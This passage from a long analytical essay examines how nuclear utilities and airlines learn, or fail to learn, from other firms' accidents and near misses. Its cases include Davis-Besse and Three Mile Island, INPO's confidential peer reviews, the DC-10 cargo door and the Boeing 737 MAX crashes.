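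The test requires evidence that the difference between the firms prevents the failure in practice. Before Flight 514 crashed, a TWA manager who had heard of United's near miss might have said that TWA's captains read their charts more carefully. Careful reading might have prevented United's near miss, but it did not prevent the crash of Flight 514, whose captain noticed the minimum altitude and descended anyway. A rule requiring crews to ask the controller for a minimum altitude would have been a much better reason for confidence.

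A real difference may also prevent only one of several chains of events that lead to failure. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Western nuclear operators could truthfully say that most of their reactors had a different design, but a different design does not prevent poor management decisions. Carroll and Fahlbruch argue that the visible chain of events is a symptom of underlying flaws in the system. The test is therefore more reliable when people apply it to those flaws as well as to the last few steps before the accident.

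A firm can use the test only if it knows the chain of causes behind a competitor's failure, and competitors often don't publish this. When they don't, the reasonable response is to treat the question as open and find out more, starting with the facts needed to judge whether the firm's own safeguards would have worked.

The people applying the test may also have a stake in the answer, because they designed the safeguard or would have to pay for a new one. To check the quality of incident reports, ESReDA suggests that workers from two sites of the same company review and criticize their reports together. The same arrangement would help here, since a visitor from the site that had the accident is well placed to judge whether the other site's supposed difference would have changed the outcome. Competitors rarely let each other's staff in for such a conversation unless an industry body arranges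 it.

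## Nuclear power: missed warnings and an industry body with sanctions

American nuclear utilities let one another's employees help inspect their plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. They founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Another plant had had a near miss of the same kind 18 months before the accident, but nobody had told Three Mile Island's operators what they needed to learn from it.

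### Davis-Besse, September 1977

The near miss took place at Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). These reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

On September 24, 1977, the plant lost the feedwater that carried heat away from the reactor, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a later account by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty. The cooling water grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

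The operators' instruments then seemed to contradict each other. The pressure was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising. At the lower pressure, water elsewhere in the system had begun to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators judged how much water the reactor had by the pressurizer level, so they concluded that it had too much and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant.

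The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it had little heat to remove. After about 20 minutes the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak. The event had no serious consequences.

On March 28, 1979, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, at close to full power. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the operators saw the water level rise, feared that the system was filling completely, and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. A light in the control room suggested that the relief valve had closed, although it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve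 if the operators had left the pumps alone. It expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion.

### Why the warning did not arrive

B&W and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, both investigated the Davis-Besse event. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at B&W, asked colleagues whether customers needed clearer instructions about when to stop the emergency pumps. A colleague replied, defending what the operators had done. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and he proposed a rule for operators. The department that dealt with customers worried that following the rule might fill the system with water and damage the plant that way, so it asked a third department to settle the question. B&W had still not sent its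 customers an instruction when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's memo.

The Kemeny Commission wrote that the warning "fell between the cracks", and that it could have prevented the accident if B&W had heeded it. An NRC official had also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was buying B&W reactors, identified the problem in his own analysis and sent it to B&W that April. B&W took nine months to respond. Neither B&W nor the NRC passed these concerns on to the utilities.

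B&W also knew that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, but did not tell its customers. Each utility could see only its own few failures, while B&W had the record for all its plants, which would have shown that the valve was unreliable. A 1974 federal study of reactor risks had estimated how often a small leak of this kind would seriously damage a reactor. The commission noted that, by the study's figures, American plants had run long enough by 1979 for one such accident to be expected.

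Competition explains little of this. In the 1970s most American utilities were monopolies in their own territories, so one could warn another without losing customers. B&W may have been reluctant to alarm its reactor buyers, but the memos mostly show engineers who disagreed about the remedy and managers who left the disagreement unresolved. A rule already required companies to report safety defects to the NRC. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* records an investigation in late 1979 into whether B&W had broken it.

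Even a notice from B&W might not have reached the control room at Three Mile Island in time. Analysts there without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and the station manager said nobody had told them how to screen them. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right department. The person who reviewed the summaries for training often left them for several more months. Operators received one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

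The plant had not learned much more from its own experience. Its relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident, and the utility responded by installing the indicator light that later misled the crew. The light addressed a real weakness, since operators could not tell whether the valve was open, but anyone who trusted it was worse off than with no light at all.

### Six days instead of eighteen months

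INPO's system for sharing events corrects most of these faults. INPO describes its rules in a part it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Members must send INPO a first record of the most urgent events within six working days, and of less urgent ones within about a month. They have 90 days to complete the record of a routine event. Even the 90-day deadline would have given other plants a full account of the Davis-Besse event by late December 1977.

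INPO's staff then screen each event and decide how widely it applies. The most important ones lead to reports at four levels.

| Level | Contents | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critically important issue or trend | Act on the recommendations |
| 2 | Recommendations on a broader concern that affects safety or reliability | Act on the recommendations |
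| 3 | Notice of important events and their lessons | Review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of notable trends | Review it and act where appropriate |

At the top two levels, INPO decides for the plants whether the causes of another firm's accident are relevant, which is the third of the five steps in learning from it. A plant manager who thinks the other plant was simply careless still has to act on the recommendations, and INPO's inspectors later check whether the plant's response worked. The screening is the weak point, because if INPO's staff misjudge an event, the whole industry may overlook it.

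INPO calls its main inspections peer reviews. Teams of about 18 to 25 experienced people examine operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies. Two years after each peer review, INPO makes a smaller visit with a basic team of four, including one person from another utility. This visit ends with a score from 1 to 5 and a meeting with the utility's chief executive, where inspectors can also raise suspicions they cannot yet support with data.

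Between visits, INPO watches each plant's figures for early signs of decline. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says a utility's head office can use a shared platform to compare its plants with the rest of the industry. INPO places each plant in one of three monitoring categories. The weakest plants must follow a recovery plan, with help from INPO and other utilities.

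INPO also shows chief executives each other's ratings. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting that discusses plant evaluations. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units. An executive who has to discuss a poor score in front of the rest of the industry has a reason to find out about problems beforehand.

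If a utility does not comply, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, or calls the company before INPO's board. An independent board that accredits training programmes can put a plant's programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC recognizes accreditation as a way of meeting its training rule, so losing it would also cause trouble with the regulator.

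### Hostages of each other

The utilities accepted such intrusive inspections because they expected another accident to threaten all of them. Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the industry after Three Mile Island, that executives learned this from the accident. They expected that the public and politicians would not distinguish careful operators from careless ones, so even the best-run utility could lose its plants because of an accident at another company. This is a strong form of the reputation commons, and it gave careful operators a motive and a justification for interfering in how other companies ran their plants.

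Rees called the result communitarian regulation. In his account, INPO's standards became a shared professional morality among people who knew each other, and executives followed them partly because they cared about their standing with their peers. INPO, in a description of itself now in NRC records, also said that any one utility's actions affect all the others, and that the industry gave it the authority to press individual members to change.

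Insurance and liability law tie the utilities together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident's costs exceed the damaged plant's own insurance, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at the rate set in 2023. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The commentator Jack Devanney, who calls the law a suicide pact, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to buy insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in name. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports more cautiously that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

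INPO's sanctions have been slow to take effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that management was responsible, and the chairman and the president soon left. Fellow executives had forced out the leaders of a large company, but only after the regulator had closed its plant. Rees himself thought that INPO's authority depended on the NRC's backing.

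It is not yet clear whether the sense of shared fate extends to new reactor companies. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although another hoped to join. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework until the NRC's rules for very small reactors were clear. INPO's executive accepts that its methods were developed around large conventional reactors. That difference matters for many technical lessons, but the public may not notice it after an accident. Some of these companies also have nothing to lose yet because they have not built their reactors.

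### How much credit INPO deserves

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Assuming US plants ran for about 400 reactor-years before the 1979 accident and 4,500 since, we would expect about 11 more accidents if the risk had stayed at one per 400 reactor-years. But a single accident is poor evidence of the earlier risk. Even if the risk had been low and constant throughout, the only accident would have had about an 8% chance of falling in the first 400 of those 4,900 reactor-years. The record therefore suggests that plants became safer but doesn't establish by how much.

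There is far more data on reliability. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. INPO says that unplanned shutdowns have also become much rarer. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but 22 of the 32 percentage points of increased output came in INPO's second decade, when the NRC was also changing its rules and utilities were preparing for competition.

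NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from the industry's lobby group, credits later improvements to the utilities, the NRC, INPO and the NRC's greater use of risk estimates, but does not say how much each contributed. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT modelling study that concluded INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show how INPO could have these effects, but its estimate depends on what the modellers assume would have happened without INPO.

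Market reform allows a clearer comparison because it reached only some plants. Almost half of the country's reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors had fewer and shorter outages. INPO covered both groups, so its existence cannot explain the difference between them. INPO's own effect is very hard to measure because every American utility with a reactor is a member, leaving none for comparison.

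INPO's accounts of its own campaigns also don't show how much its visits helped. Failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits in 2004 and stopped them once performance improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 because problems had returned. It also made more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 to plants whose operators were making basic mistakes, and reports lasting improvement. The visits may well have helped, but INPO sends teams where results have been unusually bad, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean. A fairer test would delay visits to some of the affected plants for a few months and compare the two groups.

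Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. Camacho quotes the INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so utilities would want fewer shutdowns even if they weren't worried about accidents. A precaution that requires a plant to stop producing is a harder test of INPO's influence.

### The hole in the reactor head

Davis-Besse had two more near misses after INPO's founding. On June 9, 1985, it lost all its feedwater while running at 90% power. The NRC (1985) found several operator errors and equipment failures. The crew had to act both inside and outside the control room to recover. The second near miss damaged INPO's reputation more, because the industry had had more than ten years' warning of the weakness behind it.

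In September 1991 workers at Bugey, a French nuclear plant, were testing a reactor under high pressure when they found a leak in its lid, known as the head. The control rods move in and out through metal tubes in the head, called nozzles, and one of these nozzles had cracked. The French utility EDF inspected its other reactors, found more cracks and began replacing the heads with ones whose nozzles were made of a more resistant alloy.

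American plants had nozzles made of the same alloy as Bugey's. Their owners and the NRC judged that any cracks would run along a nozzle rather than around it, and would leak long before the nozzle broke. Workers would then see white deposits of boric acid from the cooling water. This argument addressed how a nozzle would fail, so it was better than saying that French plants were different. But it relied on workers looking for deposits and taking them seriously, and it turned out to be wrong about the direction of the cracks. In 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found some that ran around the nozzles.

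The NRC then asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown on March 30, 2002. According to the advocacy group NIRS (2002), the company compromised by moving the shutdown up to February 16 and taking extra precautions until then. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water.

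Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reports that NRC staff had considered only the danger of cracked nozzles, and would have closed the plant immediately if they had known about the hole. The acid had been corroding the head for years, and plant staff had seen deposits there but failed to clean them off completely. INPO's teams had visited regularly during that period. In 2003, 12 years after the leak at Bugey, INPO started a programme of special visits to check for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

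The 1977 warning from Davis-Besse did not spread beyond B&W and the NRC. The warning from Bugey reached everybody who needed it, and EDF's response was public, so better reporting would not have helped in that case. The American industry lacked a mandatory inspection thorough enough to show whether its reason for confidence was sound.

### Chernobyl, Blayais and Fukushima

INPO had authority only over American utilities when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986. Western operators and officials stressed how different the Soviet design was, and they were largely right about the physics. A Chernobyl reactor's power rose as its cooling water turned to steam, and inserting its control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The reactors common in the West lacked this combination of faults, and most had a strong containment building.

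The Soviet industry's handling of earlier warnings looked much more familiar to American executives. A reactor of the same type had been damaged near Leningrad in 1975, and tests at Ignalina in Lithuania had revealed the fault in the control rods in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know enough about either event to recognize the risk they were taking. American executives could be confident that their own reactors would not explode in the same way, but not that an American manufacturer would have passed on such a warning.

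The world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989 to exchange experience and inspect one another's plants. WANO copied INPO's methods but had much less power. Its peer reviews were at first voluntary, and a poor rating carried fewer consequences because utilities in different countries had different regulators and insurers.

On December 27, 1999, a storm drove water over the flood defences of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-western France. The water flooded parts of two reactor units and disabled safety pumps, and the storm cut some of the plant's outside power lines. The reactors were not damaged, but the flood showed that water could disable several supposedly independent safety systems at once. EDF reassessed its flood defences and strengthened them at Blayais and elsewhere.

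Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on the coast, with emergency generators and electrical panels in basements. An inquiry by Japan's parliament later found that by 2006 both the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the Japanese regulator knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. TEPCO had not built adequate defences by March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. TEPCO belonged to WANO and could have learned from its own calculations and from floods in other countries. The process failed at the fourth step, when the company had to spend money to protect against an event its managers thought very unlikely.

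Filters on containment buildings raise the same problem of cost. According to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, European regulators responded to the American accident at Three Mile Island by requiring filters to clean radioactive gas that operators might have to release in an emergency, but American and Japanese regulators did not. At Fukushima, unfiltered gas from three reactors contaminated land, and about 100,000 people had to relocate for the long term. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million per reactor, but the agency's commissioners declined to order them.

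Within a week of the Fukushima tsunami, INPO told American plants to check the equipment and procedures they would need if they lost all power or suffered a severe flood. The NRC issued its first orders a year later. This is one of the clearest cases of an industry checking itself before a new rule existed. NRC inspectors who followed up on the checks still found that some emergency equipment at some plants was missing, badly maintained or hard to use.

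### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without most of what gives INPO its power. Members of the industry's American trade association had to sign up to codes of practice, but in the 1990s no outsiders inspected them and the association did not expel companies for poor performance. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found from the industry's pollution records for 1987 to 1996 that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

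Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data for 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they found that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%, which implies a fall from roughly 4.3 to 1.3.

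One explanation for the difference is that an explosion harms the company itself, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and stops production, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has a reason to use that knowledge even if nobody checks. If this is right, an industry body can do without sanctions where a precaution also saves the firm money, and needs them most where it does not. The explanation remains tentative because both estimates depend on how well the researchers allowed for the kinds of companies that chose to join.

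The association later made members obtain certification from outside auditors. Barnett and King found that accidents did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began, but they measured harm by share prices, and investors may have been reassured by the programme's existence as much as by its results. INPO's situation was also easier in some ways, because it had a few dozen members to watch, they ran similar equipment, and any company that wanted to operate a reactor already needed a government licence.

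### What the public cannot see

INPO keeps its ratings and evaluation reports confidential. Members can read each other's event reports on a secure website, and the NRC receives some of the data under an agreement with INPO. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group that had asked the NRC for INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The court held that the agency could withhold information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish.

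The system depends on evaluators being willing to criticize a plant harshly, and confidentiality makes this easier. If evaluations were public, inspectors could hardly pass on suspicions they could not prove, and employees of other utilities might hesitate to give a low score that could lower a company's share price.

Because INPO's ratings are secret, people who live near a plant can read the reports of significant events that it must file with the NRC, but cannot find out whether its own industry considers it one of the worst in the country. Outsiders also cannot check the ratings by testing whether low scores come before trouble, or see how INPO rated Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor head.

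The secrecy of INPO's evaluations matters more if the government inspects less. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's assessments far more intrusive than anything the agency does, and has justified plans to reduce inspections by saying the industry has a strong safety culture. With fewer inspections, the public would have to trust evaluations it cannot read, and some new reactor companies have not agreed to undergo them. INPO could publish its scores after ten years, when they would no longer embarrass most of the managers involved, and researchers could then compare them with what happened at each plant.

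## Aviation: shared reports, independent investigation and their limits

American nuclear plants learn of each other's weaknesses largely through an industry body that keeps its findings confidential. Airlines rely more on government agencies, which publish the causes of accidents and can order every operator of an aircraft type to make repairs. Airlines can also learn from near misses through a reporting system that the FAA set up in 1975, after the crash of TWA Flight 514.

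Flying has become much safer under these arrangements, but some warnings have not prevented later accidents. A cargo door failure nearly brought down a DC-10 in 1972, and the same kind of failure destroyed another in 1974. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed in service after its first fatal crash and had a second more than four months later. In 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, on a helicopter route that air traffic controllers had wanted to move since a near miss in 2013.

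### Investigators who cannot make rules

In June 1983 a fire broke out on an Air Canada DC-9, which made an emergency landing near Cincinnati. Smoke filled the cabin, and 23 of the 46 people aboard died. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* credits the lessons of this accident with bringing smoke detectors and floor-level lighting into airliners. The NTSB investigated and published its findings. The FAA then made the equipment compulsory, so American airlines had to install it whether or not they thought a similar fire could happen to them.

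The NTSB does not make rules or direct air traffic, so it is free to criticize the FAA, which does both. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions involved in an accident may lend experts to the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. American law also bars the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, although courts can still hear the facts its investigators gathered. This restriction reduces the legal risk of cooperating.

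Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on international civil aviation makes prevention, rather than blame, the purpose of an accident investigation. Asterisk's *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash* gives an early example from 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Investigators concluded that neither crew was at fault, because the crews probably could not have seen each other in time. They attributed the collision to the lack of any positive means of preventing one, a problem that every airline shared.

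Annex 13 works only if governments follow it. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, has been pressing governments to comply and rejects complexity and political sensitivity as excuses. Investigations also take time. The NTSB needed a year to complete its report on the 2025 collision, although it sent the FAA urgent recommendations after about six weeks.

### The DC-10's cargo door

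The NTSB can only recommend a repair. The FAA can require one by issuing an airworthiness directive, which obliges every American operator of an aircraft type to inspect or repair it by a deadline. Regulators in other countries usually adopt the directive. A manufacturer's service bulletin may describe the same repair, but airlines can generally choose whether and when to carry it out.

On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still under pressure, so part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables beneath it. The pilots managed to land, and everyone survived. A worker had been able to force the door's outside handle shut even though the latches had not fully engaged.

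Within a month the NTSB recommended a lock whose handle would not close unless the door was secure, and vents that would let the pressure equalize before the floor gave way. FAA staff wanted to issue a directive, but the agency's head agreed informally with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to deal with the door through service bulletins. Airlines received instructions to add a small window for checking the locking pins and a plate that made the handle harder to force, but nobody required them to add the vents.

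An engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage for McDonnell Douglas, wrote to his managers that more doors would come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. The managers did not pass on the warning because they feared that doing so would mean Convair had to pay for the changes.

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people aboard died. McDonnell Douglas's records showed the door as fully modified, but workers had never fitted the plate. The window was in place, but the man who closed the door did not know what it was for.

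The manufacturer knew about the near miss and had already designed a remedy, so Turkish Airlines did not need to hear about it from a competitor. The failure came at the fourth step, making the change. A directive would have set a deadline and given inspectors a reason to check the work, though it might not have exposed a false record. The FAA ordered changes to the door after the crash, and later required stronger or better-vented floors in wide-body aircraft.

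Airlines can also miss directives. In 2008 a congressional inquiry examined how Southwest Airlines had flown 46 aircraft that were overdue for mandatory crack inspections, and how an FAA supervisor had let it keep flying them. The FAA became stricter with other airlines, some of which abruptly grounded aircraft. Critics then accused the agency of being harsh and legalistic (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

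### Reports without names

Investigators study accidents thoroughly but can investigate only a few near misses. The FAA therefore invited pilots, controllers and others to report hazards. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the programme began in April 1975, and that August the FAA handed the reports to NASA. The FAA expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them.

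NASA's staff first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which they pass to the authorities with the names attached. They remove identifying details from all other reports and send urgent warnings to the FAA and anyone else who needs them. The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA (2021) says it also removes company names, which prevents competitors from using an airline's own pilots' reports against it.

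A pilot who reports breaking a rule can avoid a fine or a suspended licence only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have no other violation on record in the previous five years, and must send the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule. It can also investigate if it hears of the event from another source, but it may not use the report itself.

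AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says pilots often file a report to gain this protection. The incentive brings in reports of events people would otherwise hide, but it also affects which events NASA hears about. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more reason to report than one who notices a confusing chart but breaks no rule. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how common a hazard is.

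In April 2024 a crew approaching runway 19 at Washington National received an alert from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. A helicopter was about 300 feet below them. They never saw it, and the controller had not mentioned it. They adjusted their descent and landed safely. They reported the event to NASA and suggested that controllers keep airliners farther from helicopters flying along the river.

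NASA put the report in a public database, where the FAA, the Army or any airline could read it. But NASA cannot change routes, and a helicopter operator would have had trouble recognizing its own aircraft in a report without names. Nine months later, the fatal collision happened near another runway at the same airport.

### Learning from routine flights

Airlines also run their own reporting programmes. At most large American carriers, a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews pilots' reports. Software can search flight-recorder data from routine flights for hard landings, fast approaches and collision alerts, whether or not a pilot reported them.

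More than 250 organizations, including 45 airlines, now contribute to an American programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), up from 42 in 2012. The non-profit MITRE Corporation combines the data after removing names. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) describes similar programmes in Europe and at IATA, and says airlines can use pooled data to compare themselves with others that fly the same aircraft. An airline with unusually many fast approaches at one airport can thus find out whether its own training or the airport is the more likely cause.

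Because recorders run on every flight, analysts also have data from the uneventful flights that accident reports leave out. This corrects much of the bias that Denrell describes. But someone still has to notice the risk in a flight that ended safely. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) mentions a Boeing 737 accident on a fairly short runway, where a risky approach had worked before.

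Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, examined American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger. Pooled data are most useful for these less obvious near misses, because a pattern across thousands of flights can reveal a danger that no single crew noticed.

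### How much safer, and why

The American fatal accident rate stopped falling in the early 1990s, according to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*. Airlines expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. If the accident rate stayed the same, the number of accidents would double too, and the industry feared that the public would lose confidence.

Government and industry responded in the late 1990s by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which includes the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its working groups review past accidents, list possible remedies, and judge how likely each is to prevent similar accidents. Members then agree on a plan and carry out their own parts of it. According to ISHN, they had to work together because a change in one part of aviation, such as cockpit equipment, can affect others, such as the work of controllers.

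CAST claims that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Flying undoubtedly became safer, but the percentage is uncertain because fatal accidents are so rare. If airlines had ten fatal accidents in one decade and the risk then halved, they would expect five in the next, but about one time in eight they would have two or fewer. That would look like a fall of at least 80%. The mid-1990s are also a poor baseline, because two crashes killed 340 people in the United States in 1996 alone.

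Madsen and colleagues give a figure of 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers for American aviation, but they probably mean passenger-miles. At about 800 million passengers a year, the figure as written would imply one death in roughly 40 years, and a single crash near Buffalo in 2009 killed 49 people on board.

Factors other than CAST may also have contributed to the improvement. A 1991 Cato Institute article attributed earlier gains partly to better maintenance and safer aircraft, especially jets. Both maintenance and aircraft continued to improve. Accident rates also fell in other countries, whose airlines fly the same aircraft models. The FAA made some of CAST's remedies compulsory, including better terrain warning equipment, so it is hard to separate CAST's effect from the FAA's.

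But better aircraft are partly a result of learning. Terrain warnings spread because of crashes like Flight 514, and an airline that buys a new aircraft benefits from the lessons of other airlines' accidents, even if its managers have never heard of those accidents.

Issues in Science and Technology criticized the programme that included CAST for concentrating on past accidents without also anticipating new hazards, and for looking at accidents mainly from the pilot's point of view. Both criticisms apply to the later failure of the 737 MAX.

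### Regulators and airlines together

In *No Firm Is an Island*, Madsen and Desai (2018) studied how learning at large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011 depended on regulators and other organizations that act on a whole industry. They found that airlines' rates of learning from failure varied with how strongly and actively these organizations monitored them, and concluded that such outside forces were a major driver of improvement.

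Airlines may still have learned much for themselves. Suppose an accident elsewhere lowers an airline's risk by 1% where monitoring is weak and by 3% where it is strong. Two-thirds of the improvement under strong monitoring then depends on the monitors, but the airline's own managers may contribute to all of it, because a thorough public investigation gives them better information. Since monitoring and vicarious learning can reinforce each other, researchers cannot use a finding about rates of learning to divide the credit neatly between them.

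A worldwide sample makes it possible to compare regulators, which is harder with Haunschild and Sullivan's American sample because airlines in one country usually answer to the same regulator. But strong regulators are more common in rich countries, whose airlines tend to have newer aircraft and use better-equipped airports. The most convincing comparison therefore follows the same airlines before and after their government changed how it monitored them.

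The result agrees with Dahlin and Baum's work on railroads, where other railroads' accidents improved safety largely through recommendations and regulation. It also suggests that if airlines depend on regulators and manufacturers to interpret accidents, a mistake by those organizations can leave every airline exposed at once.

### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX had a near miss on its way from Bali to Jakarta. A sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, which caused software called MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using and flew on by hand.

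The night before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, a crew from the same airline flew the aircraft and recorded several faults in the maintenance log, but not how they had regained control. Mechanics worked on parts that had not caused the problem and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning another crew took off in it without knowing what the first crew had done. They could not stop the nose from dropping, and all 189 people aboard died.

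Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It sent airlines a bulletin eight days after the crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. This was very fast, but the directive told pilots how to respond to the fault and left the software unchanged, so MCAS still relied on one sensor at a time. While Boeing worked on rewriting the software, the aircraft kept flying on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and react correctly within seconds.

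People had reasons to focus on Lion Air. The European Union had banned the airline from its airspace for almost a decade, until 2016. When Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings in November, Boeing issued a public statement describing the mechanics' work on the aircraft and noting that the investigators had not reported whether the crew followed the correct procedure. The statement did not mention MCAS. Some American pilots were more alarmed, and their union at American Airlines met Boeing that month and complained that nobody had told them about the software.

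The investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash criticized the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination as well as Boeing's design, and found that a repair company in Florida had set the sensor wrongly. But better maintenance would not have protected other airlines from the hazard, because a bird strike can also make a sensor fail. Better pilots were a stronger defence, though nobody had shown that ordinary crews could cope while several alarms sounded at once.

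In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 45-year lifetime, or one every three years, if nothing changed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing finished the new software. The next crash came little more than three months after the analysis, when less than a tenth of the expected fleet was in service. The analysis was probably too optimistic in assuming that nearly all crews would respond correctly, though the timing of the crash could also have been bad luck.

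On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The airline had a much better reputation than Lion Air and had received Boeing's bulletin. The crew cut power to the motor, as the bulletin instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. China grounded the 737 MAX within a day. The United States grounded it on March 13 and kept it grounded for 20 months. The new software compares readings from two sensors.

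Airlines had heard about the first crash, and many flew the same aircraft, which made their situation very similar to Lion Air's. But each airline could easily see how it differed from Lion Air, and few could examine software that Boeing had only just disclosed. The bulletin and the directive also gave airlines steps to take, which may have made the problem look solved.

### The Potomac collision

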